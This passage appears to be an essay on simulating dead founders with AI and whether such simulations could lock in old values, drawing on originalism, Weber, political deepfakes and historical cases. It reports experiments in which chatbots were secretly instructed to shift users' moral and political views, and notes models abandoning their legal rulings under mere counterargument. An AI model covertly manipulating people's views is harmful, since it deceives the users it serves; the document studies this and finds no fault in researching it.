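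Original public meaning is what the words communicated to readers at the time. Rappaport and McGinnis (2024), in *What Is Original Public Meaning?*, call it the fundamental building block of originalism. *Statistically Significant Judging* (Simon 2026) explains that some originalists have ordinary citizens in mind, while Rappaport and McGinnis prefer the meaning that the terms had in law. Neither theory needs a simulated founder, since Madison was only one reader, and a model trained on texts of the period would suit both better. In a speech reported in the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence could make originalist analysis easier, federal appeals judge says*, Judge Bush of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, similarly suggested that an AI with access to enough historical writing, including personal letters, might give an "expert opinion" on what a phrase meant, though he thought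 the technology was "not there yet".

Original expected applications are the results that people at the time thought a text would have. The Congress that proposed the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" in 1789 prescribed up to 39 lashes for theft the next year, so it evidently did not expect the ban to cover flogging. A frozen version of a founder would reproduce such expectations. Many originalists treat expectations only as evidence of meaning, and courts sometimes depart from them, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954).

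The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason for departing from the founders' own views. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined telling his children not to treat other people unfairly. He would have some examples in mind, but if a child later convinced him that something else was unfair, he would say his instruction had covered it all along. He had asked them to follow the concept of fairness, not his own conception of it (his view of what fairness requires). On this reading, the Eighth Amendment forbids whatever is really cruel, which may well include flogging.

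An idealised simulation would try to apply a founder's concepts in this way. But Dworkin concluded that judges must make the moral argument themselves, and it is unclear what a simulated founder would add besides prestige. It can also be hard to tell whether a founder was stating a concept at all, since someone who wrote "all men" may have meant a universal principle or a rule that applied only to men.

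### Language models as originalists

Coan and Surden (2025) tested how language models handle these theories in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus act as Supreme Court justices and decide two disputes, one about abortion and one about race in university admissions, under four different sets of instructions. When the instructions simply asked for a justice committed to original public meaning, both models allowed at least some bans on abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb.

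A longer set of instructions included the same commitment but added that original meaning is often indeterminate. The original meaning would bind the justice only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise, the justice could consider precedent and moral reasoning. With these instructions, both models ruled all such bans unconstitutional. The 75% threshold was itself a choice, since the scholar whose work inspired these instructions had suggested anywhere from 60% to 90%.

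Given the short originalist instructions, both models ruled against the use of race in university admissions. Yet Coan and Surden describe a fairly strong academic consensus that the original meaning permits it, and they suggest that the models may have associated originalism with political conservatism. A simulated founder could similarly reflect the political views of the people who quote the founder most often today.

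Both models also reversed their answers in all eight combinations of question and instructions after hearing standard counterarguments. This was a small illustration with models from 2024, and current ones are probably less easily swayed. But a more consistent model's answers would still depend on its instructions, because the short and long versions describe different theories and a capable model ought to answer them differently. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment", meaning that if judges remove value judgments from one stage of a decision, they reappear at another.

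Simon found that the choice of sources matters too. A detailed study of founding-era usage had concluded that "religion" in the First Amendment originally meant theistic religion. ChatGPT at first disagreed, citing Supreme Court decisions from 1947 and 1961 among other support. When Simon limited it to sources that an originalist would accept, it agreed with the study. After Simon reworded the questions, it agreed that an originalist could reasonably conclude the opposite, and cited the same sources.

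Nobody can ask eighteenth-century readers which of ChatGPT's answers was right. Models can be compared with living people, but *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that their judgments about the ordinary meaning of legal language were at best moderately correlated with human ones. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers. Some judges are more hopeful. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He defended the practice in a separate opinion, though the court decided the case on other grounds. *The Dead Law Theory* offers a reason to expect more of this: originalists who treat interpretation as recovering historical usage have little basis for refusing a machine that measures it.

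### Telling value drift from learning

An institution that runs an informed version needs to distinguish a proper response to new information from value drift, a change that the founder's original values would not endorse. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose three signs of drift:

1. The founder stated a value so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the informed version now contradicts it.
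2. A less-informed version hears a short but accurate summary of what the informed version wants, and is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken.
3. The verdict depends on something that the informed versions themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

Madison's change of mind about a national bank is a good test because he lived to defend it. In 1791 he told Congress that it had no power to charter a bank. In 1816, as president, he signed a charter for one because he had concluded that twenty years of practice by every branch of government, with public support, had settled the question. This would probably count as drift by the first sign, unless the institution classed his earlier opinion as a judgment rather than a value. The second sign is harder to apply. The Madison of 1791 might have been appalled by a summary of the 1816 decision,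 but he had also written in *The Federalist* in 1788 that practice settles the meaning of obscure laws. The third sign would be absent if copies of Madison reached the same view regardless of the order in which they heard the arguments. An institution that treated any single sign as conclusive could therefore reject a change that its founder really made. It could also get opposite rulings on the bank from simulations of Madison frozen in 1791 and in 1816.

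Suppose that an informed Madison hears a good argument for equal citizenship and accepts it. His new view contradicts his clear statements in favour of resettlement but fits his equally clear statement about every human being, so somebody applying the first sign must decide which of these expresses his values. The second sign in effect gives a veto to the Madison of 1836, who would hear only a summary of the argument that might have persuaded him in full. Almost any real moral advance can sound like a broken rule to someone who hasn't followed the reasoning. If the institution respects every such veto, its informed version will behave much like a frozen one on the questions that matter most.

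The third sign seems the most useful, since it doesn't favour the founder's earlier opinions. The models that Coan and Surden tested would probably have failed it, because they gave in to every counterargument. But passing is weak evidence of fidelity, since copies of a language model could agree regardless of order just because they share a bias from their training. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim the signs settle the matter. They think what counts as drift depends on the institution's goal, and hope many institutions would want reflection and learning to influence them.

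### Choosing between the versions

A simulation limited to what a founder knew may offer no useful guidance on new conditions, but if it is told about those conditions, its answers may depend on who chose the information.

The best defence of a frozen version is that its limits are easy to see. If a simulated Madison recommended sending Black citizens to Liberia, the institution would overrule it at once, and might then feel freer to overrule it on other subjects. A frozen version could therefore entrench the founder's views less than an informed one that never gives embarrassing advice, though it would still be dangerous where an outdated judgment sounds reasonable. People can also ask it for reasons instead of rulings, and then check those reasons, such as Madison's belief that prejudice is unalterable.

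If an institution tells a simulated founder about later events, the most promising safeguard is to let opponents write the briefings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could consult many copies, each restarted from the stored original, give them different summaries with the evidence in different orders, and let them discuss which summaries are fair. Rival factions could each brief a copy of Madison on American history since his death in 1836. If the copies still agreed, no faction could have produced the answer just by choosing the facts, although the underlying model or the author of Madison's character description might still have produced it. If they disagreed, the institution's members would have good reason to think Madison's known values do not settle the question, and would have to decide it themselves.

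## Who would defer to a simulated founder and who would control it

No version of a simulated founder can entrench anything unless people with power act on its answers. The second premise of the lock-in argument is that they will treat those answers as binding. Much of the apparent evidence for this premise concerns reactions weaker than treating an answer as binding.

Suppose a company's board asks its simulated founder whether to close an old factory, and the simulation advises against it. The familiar voice moves one director close to tears, but she votes to close the factory anyway. Another is persuaded by the simulation's point about the cost of training new workers, which he would have found just as convincing from a consultant. A third defers to the simulation, voting to keep the factory open because the founder said so, even though she thinks the reasons are weak. A fourth has no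 reverence for the founder, but the company's articles legally oblige the board to follow the simulation.

These reactions differ most when somebody produces a better argument for closing the factory. The argument may well change the vote of a director who was persuaded by the simulation, but it won't change the vote of one who defers unless it also shakes her faith in the founder or the simulation. A director who is legally bound may agree with the argument but can't act on it until the shareholders amend the articles. A board that is only ever persuaded by its simulated founder can therefore still change its decisions. However, one reaction can lead to another, and people who weep at a founder's voice may be more willing to write the simulation's authority into the rules.

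### How authority outlives a leader

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of why people obey extraordinary leaders and what happens to that obedience when the leader dies. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, he distinguished three grounds for accepting authority: long-standing custom, rules that define offices and their powers, and charisma. He used "charisma" to mean a quality that makes followers regard a person as exceptional or even superhuman. Charismatic authority is the least stable of the three, because the leader has to keep succeeding and eventually dies. By then the followers and staff have positions and incomes that depend on the movement, so they need a successor.

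Weber listed several ways of finding a successor to a charismatic leader. Followers may look for someone who bears the right signs, as Tibetans do for a new Dalai Lama, or they may consult an oracle. The leader may name an heir, or the staff may choose one. Charisma may also pass down a bloodline or attach to an office, as when ordination makes a man a priest regardless of his personal gifts. Weber called this process the routinisation of charisma. People usually end up obeying an office or rule that they associate with the founder, and a living person is in charge of it.

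Of everything on this list, a simulated founder most resembles the oracle. Weber wrote that a leader chosen by an oracle is only as legitimate as the method of selection. Deference to a simulation would likewise depend on whether followers trusted the people who built it and how they built it.

The simulation would also lack the power to overturn established rules, which Weber thought typical of charisma. His example was Jesus's formula, "It is written, but I say unto you". A living founder can repudiate a famous teaching and persuade followers to accept the change. If a simulated founder repudiated one, followers would probably report a fault and the developers would fix it. Its authority would therefore be closer to that of custom, even though it spoke in a charismatic leader's voice.

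Weber's account also suggests that deference is most likely where no living person has settled authority. Popes and senior judges have settled powers, so they would lose influence to a simulated founder and could refuse to recognise it. A young religious movement whose leader died without an heir has urgent questions and nobody entitled to answer them, and a family firm with feuding heirs is in a similar position. This is only a prediction, but it implies that the institutions most inclined to obey a simulation would often be small or new, and these are also the least likely to last for centuries.

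### Applause for an AI Charlie Kirk

In September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, an American conservative and Christian activist. Religion News Service's *Charlie Kirk's AI resurrection ushers in a new era of digital grief* reports that Jack Graham, the pastor of Prestonwood Baptist Church, a Texas megachurch, paused his sermon that weekend to play about a minute of audio in a clone of Kirk's voice. Somebody seems to have generated the words by asking a chatbot what Kirk would say about his own death. The congregation applauded, then gave a standing ovation. At least two other large churches, in Arizona and California, played the clip during services the same day, and people applauded there too.

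All three churches told their congregations that AI had made the clip, so its emotional force did not depend on deceiving anyone. Graham also invited his listeners to "hear what Charlie is saying", and they seem to have had no trouble treating the words as Charlie's while knowing that AI had produced them. A TikTok influencer wept as she listened to the clip, which she had clearly labelled as AI.

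But applause is poor evidence of deference. The message was to take up their cross and return to the fight, which most listeners presumably wanted to do already, and clapping didn't commit them to anything. A better test would be whether the congregation followed a message they opposed, such as a call to replace Graham. The churches were also using the clip as a sermon illustration, and no decision depended on it.

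Another AI Kirk video, which circulated online, addressed a more open question. It showed him in a white robe and angel's wings, praising the bond between the United States and Israel. American conservatives were divided over Israel, and Kirk had reportedly been trying to calm that dispute shortly before his death. The video made him appear to support one side, but anyone on the other side could dismiss it as a fake or take a few minutes to make an AI Kirk who disagreed.

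### What the persuasion experiments measured

Whether AI can persuade people is much better studied than whether they defer to it. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to judge scenarios such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants rated the immorality of each act on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to shift their judgments, and four with a chatbot that kept away from moral questions. If a participant's first rating was above five, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below five, for strictness. These are the average ratings:

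| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided moral questions (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that few noticed the manipulation. Some of the change in ratings may not be due to the chatbot, because it always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. The control ratings began near the middle, so they are a weak check for this drift, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as the explanation.

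The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers. The researchers point out that they had told the chatbot to target judgments of immorality, not punishment. The gap still matters for the second premise, because a board or church council's decisions are more like imposing a punishment than giving a rating.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied many more people in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters spend four weeks getting to know it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally, while the rest used an unmodified version.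 At the end, some of those with the unmodified version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have moved the vote by roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

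The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more chances. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Its users were also somewhat more likely than others to call the chatbot biased, and somewhat less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

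The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which may make it look stronger than it was. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations shrank to 0.10 after three weeks. Still, participants changed their answers even though they recognised the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, so labelling a simulated founder might not protect people much.

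Consulting a simulated founder is more like the open conversation. A board that asks about a factory has chosen the subject and is waiting for the answer, so the controller does not need to look for openings. The tiny covert effect is therefore less reassuring than it first seems. If a controller slanted the founder's advice, the advice would be open and only the slant would be covert, and Velez and colleagues did not test that combination.

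Another experiment, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, suggests that conversation with AI may weaken convictions more easily than it strengthens them. Researchers used a chatbot to try to strengthen some participants' political views and weaken those of others. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence of strengthening. If simulated founders had the same effect, their arguments would do little to entrench beliefs, but they might make followers less sure of their own judgment and so more inclined to defer.

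None of these experiments used a simulated founder. They also didn't measure deference, because the chatbots had to persuade people with arguments. Researchers could separate deference from persuasion by giving members of an institution the same advice from either a simulated founder or an ordinary assistant, and including the reasons in only half the cases. If the founder's name changed votes even when no reasons were given, that would be good evidence of deference. The votes would need to be real and about something the members cared about, because people can easily go along with a founder in a questionnaire, where their answers have no consequences.

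### Founders who praise their successors

A sceptic might accept that some people will defer to a simulated founder but doubt that this will do much to preserve old values. On this view, whoever controls the simulation decides what the founder says, and so uses the founder's prestige to promote their own current aims.

The early political uses fit this view. M. Karunanidhi governed the Indian state of Tamil Nadu for nearly two decades and died in 2018. Al Jazeera's *How AI is resurrecting dead Indian politicians as election looms* (2024) describes an AI-generated video, shown at a friend's book launch in January 2024, in which he gave an eight-minute speech. He congratulated his friend and praised his own son, M. K. Stalin, who was the state's chief minister and led his old party, the DMK. Local party members supplied the script and party staff vetted it. Senthil Nayagam, whose firm made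 the video, said that attributing a statement to a particular person "gives more value to it".

Later that year, at the party's 75th anniversary, the AI Karunanidhi assured voters that Stalin was his true successor, according to South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* (2025). In Weber's terms, this was a leader naming his heir, though Karunanidhi had died six years earlier. The opposition party, the AIADMK, used an AI version of its own dead leader, Jayalalithaa, to voice concerns about Stalin's government. Such videos let campaigners show a dead leader saying what they could previously only claim the leader would have wanted. One maker of such videos told South First that nobody was trying to fool the public.

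There is little sign that this brought in new supporters. The political scientist Sandeep Shastri thought the videos would strengthen existing loyalties without changing anyone's preference, and would work less well on people under 30. In the 2026 election the DMK won 59 seats, 74 fewer than five years earlier, and Stalin lost his constituency, according to ISAS, a research institute in Singapore. A new party led by Vijay, a charismatic film star, came first with the help of women and younger voters, defeating two parties that had both simulated dead leaders. Many things affect elections, and the videos may have made no difference.

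In 2025 the White House and PragerU, a conservative media organisation, opened the Founders Museum, an exhibition with more than 40 short AI videos of figures from the American Revolution. NPR reported that in one of them John Adams says "facts do not care about your feelings", a phrase that many Americans associate with Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator and PragerU presenter. PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, called the videos careful interpretations grounded in the founders' own writings. Her claim has some support here, because Adams told a Boston jury in 1770 that facts are stubborn things which our passions cannot alter. But the similarity makes the modern slogan harder to spot, because a visitor who half remembers the real remark may take the slogan for a quotation.

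The exhibition also toned down a critic. Mercy Otis Warren, a writer of the period, attacked the convention that drafted the Constitution, but the historian Karin Wulf complained to NPR that the AI Warren offers bland remarks about patriotism and liberty. If later Americans knew the founding generation only through such videos, they might conclude that its members agreed with each other more than they did.

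Company leaders were invoking dead founders long before AI could simulate them. Viviane Sergi, a management scholar in Montreal, is one of a group of academics who study this practice. She told MacLellan (2022), in *Companies like Apple often invoke the spirit of their late founders*, that leaders who keep mentioning a dead founder are usually trying to legitimise a change or gain authority. Executives at Desjardins, a Canadian bank, once claimed that its founder, who died in 1920, would have approved of the sharing economy (services such as Airbnb).

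Sergi adds that the tactic can fail. People tend to give more leeway to leaders who knew the founder personally, and a chief executive who did not may seem like a fraud for claiming to speak on the founder's behalf. Any simulation whose controllers never met the person it simulates faces the same problem. But this may also be part of a simulation's appeal, because a manager who never met Matsushita can let the Matsushita AI speak instead.

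*The Specter of Corporate Necromancy* (Zohny, 2025) uses "corporate necromancy" to mean the commercial control and exploitation of digital versions of the dead. A company that hosts such a version could reprogram it to endorse products or political causes that the person would have opposed. Even a well-meaning host will have to update the system as technology changes, and each update is an opportunity to alter what it says. Zohny worries mainly about the harm to the person who died and to the memories of those left behind. But if an institution defers to a simulation of its founder, the opinions it follows may depend on the company that supplies the simulation.

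Tom Divon and Christian Pentzold examined more than 50 cases of AI simulating the dead, from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia, according to *Artificially Alive*, an AlphaGalileo press release about their study. They sorted the cases into three groups: dead celebrities put back on stage, victims of violence or injustice made to testify or protest, and private conversations with dead relatives. They call what the dead do in all of these cases "spectral labor", because the living extract data, voices and likenesses from them, often without consent.

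Their findings support the view that simulations have so far mostly served the living. They also bear on the second premise, because an institution asking its founder for instructions does not fit easily into any of the three groups. People have simulated the dead much more to entertain, campaign and console than to govern.

### Control by the living can still entrench

Simulated founders could still hinder change, because a controller can make a founder forbid a reform as easily as approve one. People who control institutions often owe their position to the existing rules, so many of them would have good reason to have the founder forbid reforms. Suppose a church's leadership opposes ordaining women and commissions a simulation of its founder that agrees. Even if the founder's real opinion was unclear, reformers will then seem to be contradicting the founder as well as the leadership.

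Controllers who used the founder's voice for their own purposes could also bind their successors, and perhaps themselves, through the simulation's past answers. A new leadership could instruct the simulation to support ordination, but members would remember its earlier answers opposing it, and some would ask which answer was the founder's. The more often the institution had presented the simulation as authentic, the more embarrassing a reversal would be.

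Both sides of a dispute can claim the support of the same dead founders, as happened at HP. In 2002 Carly Fiorina, HP's first outside chief executive, wanted to buy Compaq, a rival computer maker, and insisted that "Bill and Dave" would have approved. Bill Hewlett had died the year before and David Packard in 1996. Their sons disagreed, and as Sergi told MacLellan, the plan involved mass layoffs, which the founders had always tried to avoid. Shareholders narrowly approved the merger. If Fiorina had controlled a simulation of Hewlett and Packard, she might have had it recommend the layoffs, though the sons could have responded with their own simulation.

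The fullest example of such a contest comes from another Indian state, Maharashtra. Bal Thackeray founded the Shiv Sena, a Hindu nationalist party, in 1966 and died in 2012. In 2022 Eknath Shinde rebelled against the leadership of Thackeray's son Uddhav and split the party. In April 2025 Uddhav's faction played its supporters a 13-minute speech in an AI version of the founder's voice, describing it as what Thackeray would have said had he been alive. Deccan Herald reported that the speech began with his trademark greeting, attacked Shinde's party and its ally the BJP, and sounded more like Uddhav's own campaign speeches.

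Shinde said that the speech demeaned Thackeray and that Uddhav had betrayed his father's ideals. A member of parliament from Uddhav's side replied that people who had formed a "fake Shiv Sena" should not comment, according to The Week's *Shinde slams Sena UBT for recreating Bal Thackeray's voice through AI* (2025). The simulation did not settle the dispute between the factions, and each side judged it by its existing opinion of the people who had made it, much as one would expect from Weber's remark about oracles.

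Uddhav's opponents were also already circulating genuine old videos of Thackeray condemning the Congress party, which had since become Uddhav's ally. These were more useful against him than a simulation. Whoever controls a simulated founder can make it say anything on matters the founder never addressed, but a well-preserved archive makes it risky to contradict the founder's known words. Such an archive limits misuse, but it also favours old values over new ones, because conservatives can play the recording of an opinion that a reformer wants the simulated founder to drop, and the reformer then has to explain it.

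Shinde's party could have commissioned its own simulation of Thackeray from the same speeches. Rivals would not need the original data either. Zohny points out that anyone who can talk to a simulation can interview it at length and train a close copy on its answers, and that encryption and keeping the system offline do not fully prevent this. A faction could copy the official simulation and then change the opinions it disliked.

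The effect of rival simulations would depend on who listens to them. If members consult more than one and get conflicting answers, they will find it hard to defer and will have to weigh the reasons themselves. But if each faction hears only its own simulation, every faction may become more rigid, and compromise will look like disloyalty to the founder. The institution would then hold several entrenched doctrines instead of one.

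### What would make one version official

In the Shiv Sena dispute, India's Election Commission had to decide which faction was the real party. In February 2023, it gave the party's name and bow-and-arrow symbol to Shinde's faction, according to Outlook India. It based the decision on which faction had the majority of the party's legislators and did not try to find out what Thackeray would have wanted. The losing faction had the founder's son and later used a simulation of the founder's voice.

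Uddhav's faction challenged the decision in the Supreme Court. *Shiv Sena Row* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that at a hearing in October 2026, the judges questioned the use of a legislative majority as the test and asked why the Commission had not withheld the symbol from both sides. *Let Shiv Sena factions select their own symbols* (Roy) reports that the court suggested, in a remark from the bench and not a ruling, that the factions should fight on their own strength and not on Thackeray's. Applied to simulations, this suggestion would mean that no version of the founder is official when heirs cannot agree.

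A founder could authorize a simulation before death, for example by sitting for interviews and approving the results. That approval would carry great moral weight but would not by itself oblige a board to do anything. Heirs or a company might own the recordings and use that ownership to suppress competitors. This would be harder in India, where dead people have no established legal rights over their voice or likeness, according to a policy consultant who spoke to Al Jazeera.

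To make a simulation's answers legally binding, an institution would have to name the simulation in its own rules, such as a company's articles, a church's constitution or a trust deed. The founder's blessing or a monopoly on the recordings would not be enough. The institution would also need to specify which decisions the simulation governs, which version counts, and who may amend the arrangement. British company law requires directors to exercise independent judgment but allows them to act in a way the company's constitution authorises, so a clause about a simulated founder might conceivably be upheld, though the case would be new to the courts.

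The rules would also have to put somebody in charge of updates, because even a frozen version needs security fixes and new hardware, and its suppliers may close. Whoever certifies that the updated simulation still counts as the founder would hold the same kind of power as the attendants who spoke for the Inca royal mummies. In Weber's terms, that person would occupy an office, and rival factions would have strong reasons to fight over it.

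## Dead leaders and founders whose authority resisted change

Five centuries ago, the attendants who spoke for the mummies of Inca kings did much of what a simulated founder would do. When people brought a dead king a question, the attendants answered in his name.

### The Inca kings who kept their estates

When an Inca ruler died, his relatives preserved his body and went on serving him. The Laboratorium's *A Dozen Immortal Emperors Jostling for Position* (2008) quotes a history that describes the mummies riding out on litters, attended by pages and by women with fly whisks. Each dead king kept his palaces, his clothes and even his fingernail parings. His close kin formed a group called a *panaqa*, which ran his lands and lived on the income. Macmillan's *The Inca Model of Empire*, a textbook chapter, calls this split inheritance, because one son received the royal title while the panaqa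 kept the property. A new king therefore had to find his own land, and some archaeologists think this need drove much of the empire's expansion.

According to *Inca Political Power* (Lane, 2022), the panaqa also chose one or more of its members to speak for the dead king as an oracle. Pedro Pizarro, who came to Peru as a teenage page to his relative Francisco, left a rare eyewitness description. An Inca captain allied with the Spaniards wanted to marry a woman who belonged to a dead king's household, and Francisco sent Pedro to ask for her. Pedro expected to meet a living man but found a wrapped body on a litter, with a man sitting on one side and a woman on the other. After the interpreter made the request, the man looked at the woman for a while, and then both announced that their dead lord consented. They would have found it hard to refuse a request from the commander of the Spanish army.

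Ownership was the main thing that resisted change under this system. A living king could make laws and lead armies, but much of the best land around Cuzco, the capital, belonged to his predecessors, and each king's death added another estate. By the 1520s there were almost a dozen royal mummies. Pedro Pizarro complained that the dead controlled "the greater part of the people, treasure, expenses, and vices" of the empire.

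One king reportedly tried to end this. After Huayna Capac died in about 1527, his son Huáscar ruled from Cuzco, while another son, Atahualpa, stayed in the north with the best of the army. Pedro Pizarro writes that Huáscar lost his temper with the mummies and said he should bury them all and take what they had, because the dead owned the best of everything in his kingdom. On this account, the nobles who lived off the mummies came to hate him and favoured Atahualpa, which would partly explain why Huáscar lost his throne when Atahualpa's generals captured him in 1532.

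This story is uncertain for several reasons. Pizarro finished his book in 1571, nearly forty years after the events. Juan de Betanzos, who tells a similar story, had married a former wife of Atahualpa, and her family had a strong motive to make Huáscar look impious. The panaqas also seem to have been divided. Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa, writing in 1572, reports that Atahualpa's generals burned the mummy of Topa Inca, Huáscar's grandfather, and killed many of the kin who served it, because that group had supported Huáscar. Sarmiento had his own agenda, since he wrote for a viceroy who wanted to show that the Incas had been tyrants. The Incas had no alphabetic writing, so nearly all the evidence comes through Spanish authors and their interpreters. They also had no fixed rule of succession, and two ambitious brothers, one with a veteran army, could easily have fought a civil war without any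 quarrel over mummies. Huáscar probably lost some support because of his threat, but nobody can say how much.

The system may have lasted about a century before the Spanish conquest broke it. Even then, families kept hiding and tending the kings' bodies until a Spanish magistrate, Juan Polo de Ondegardo, found most of them in 1559. The system was strong because the people who spoke for each dead king had land and labour that the living king didn't control. A simulated founder that held a large block of shares through a trust would have similar protectors, who would have a reason to defend it even if its advice was poor.

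### Mao's successors and the Two Whatevers

After Mao Zedong died in September 1976, his successors had his writings but could not ask him new questions. The next month the new leader, Hua Guofeng, arrested the Gang of Four, the radical faction around Mao's widow. In February 1977 the Party's leading newspapers published an editorial promising to uphold whatever policy decisions Mao had made and to follow whatever instructions he had given, two promises known as the Two Whatevers. Taken literally, they made permanent both the Cultural Revolution, the decade of purges and upheaval that Mao had begun in 1966, and his dismissal of Deng Xiaoping in April 1976.

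In *The “Two Whatevers” Do Not Accord With Marxism*, Deng (1977) used Mao's own words to argue against following Mao in everything. He told two officials that Mao had often admitted that some of his statements were wrong, and had said he would be happy if later generations rated his work as 70 per cent achievements and 30 per cent mistakes. Anyone who followed Mao in everything would therefore have to accept that he was sometimes mistaken. Deng also objected to mechanically applying what Mao had said about one question, in one set of circumstances, to another. Deng had a personal stake in the argument, and remarked himself that if the “two whatevers” were correct, nothing could justify his own return to office.

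In May 1978 the *Guangming Daily*, a national newspaper, published an article arguing that practice is the sole criterion for testing truth, which implied that even Mao's policies had to be judged by their results. The Party's head of propaganda reacted harshly, but other papers reprinted the article and its view gained support. In December, Hua (1978) told senior officials in *Speech at the Closing Session of the Central Committee Work Conference* that he wished he had never proposed the Two Whatevers. He said that they had limited everyone's thinking, and he took the main responsibility. This retraction came 22 months after the editorial that had set out the Two Whatevers.

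Teiwes and Sun (2023), in *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, reject most of the usual account of these months, in which Hua used Mao's authority to keep Deng out of power. They cite an internal document showing that the leadership had settled on Deng's return a month before the editorial appeared, and they find that the phrase disappeared from the media within 11 days. In their view, Hua was already moving away from Mao's last policies and professed loyalty because large parts of the population still worshipped Mao. The dating is strong evidence that the editorial wasn't meant to block Deng. Hua's reason for professing loyalty also suggests that a dead leader can constrain successors who don't fully believe in him, provided that enough of their followers do.

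That constraint also shaped the Party's formal verdict on Mao. In talks during the drafting, published as *Remarks On Successive Drafts of the “Resolution On Certain Questions”*, Deng (1981) dismissed one version as "no good" and too depressing in tone. He insisted that the Party could on no account discard the banner of Mao Zedong Thought, its name for the official version of Mao's ideas. He said that old workers and poor peasants would not be satisfied otherwise, and that dropping it would deny the Party's own history. His solution was to say that Mao's mistakes "consisted in violations of his own correct ideas".

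The final document, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Resolution on certain questions in the history of our party* (1981), blames the Cultural Revolution for the heaviest losses since the founding of the People's Republic and holds Mao chiefly responsible. But its chapter on his legacy, *Comrade Mao Zedong's Historical Role and Mao Zedong Thought*, ranks his merits first and his errors second. It defines Mao Zedong Thought as the collective wisdom of the Party, to which many leaders had contributed, and separates it from Mao's later mistakes, so Mao himself could be wrong about Mao Zedong Thought. The Party's next such resolution, forty years later, upheld the rejection of the Cultural Revolution, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cultural Revolution was a catastrophe and Mao was responsible*.

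Deng thought Mao's leadership had generally been correct before 1957. In effect, the Party chose the Mao of the mid-1950s over the one who died in 1976, much as the controller of a simulation might choose the date at which to freeze it. The Party could do this easily because the later Mao could not reply. He had reportedly counted the Cultural Revolution as one of the two great achievements of his life, and a faithful simulation frozen in 1976 would presumably have defended it. Reformers would then have had to overrule the simulation in front of people who revered Mao.

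The resolution left the Party leadership, rather than individuals, to decide what Mao had meant. From early 1977 Deng had argued for a "comprehensive and accurate" understanding of Mao in place of the Two Whatevers, and Teiwes and Sun point out that this formula allowed the leadership to justify almost any policy. The son of Hu Yaobang, one of the leading reformers, later told them that on Mao, the formula was no different from the Two Whatevers. He was right that the leadership kept the authority to interpret Mao, but the comparison seems too harsh, since within a few years the Party had dismantled Mao's communes and let households farm for themselves.

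### North Korea's heirs and their inheritance

North Korea's Ten Principles, which appeared in April 1974, required North Koreans to make the instructions of the country's founder, Kim Il Sung, their creed and to carry them out with "unconditional obedience", in Daily NK's translation of the fifth principle. According to Daily NK's *The Road to One-Man Dictatorial Rule*, his son Kim Jong Il took the lead in promoting the principles. When Kim Il Sung died in 1994, Kim Jong Il became the person who could say what obeying his father meant. A 1998 revision of the constitution named Kim Il Sung eternal president.

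One of the instructions was to reunify Korea. Kim Il Sung had endorsed peaceful reunification in a 1972 joint statement with the South. In a text from the 1990s, collected in *Let Us Glorify the Great Achievements of Comrade Kim Il Sung* (2022), Kim Jong Il urged the country to carry out Kim Il Sung's instructions on reunification. The constitution included the goal, and a huge arch commemorating Kim Il Sung's reunification plans stood over a road into the capital.

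Kim Jong Un, the founder's grandson, abandoned the goal of reunification. King's *North Korea's New Constitution Buries the Reunification Project* traces the change to December 2023, when Kim said he no longer believed in peaceful unification. In January 2024 he called the reunification arch an eyesore, and workers demolished it within days. The revised constitution, which parliament adopted in March 2026, drops every reference to reunification and describes South Korea as a neighbouring country. Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* that the government kept the text offline until November, when it restored the constitution to an official website.

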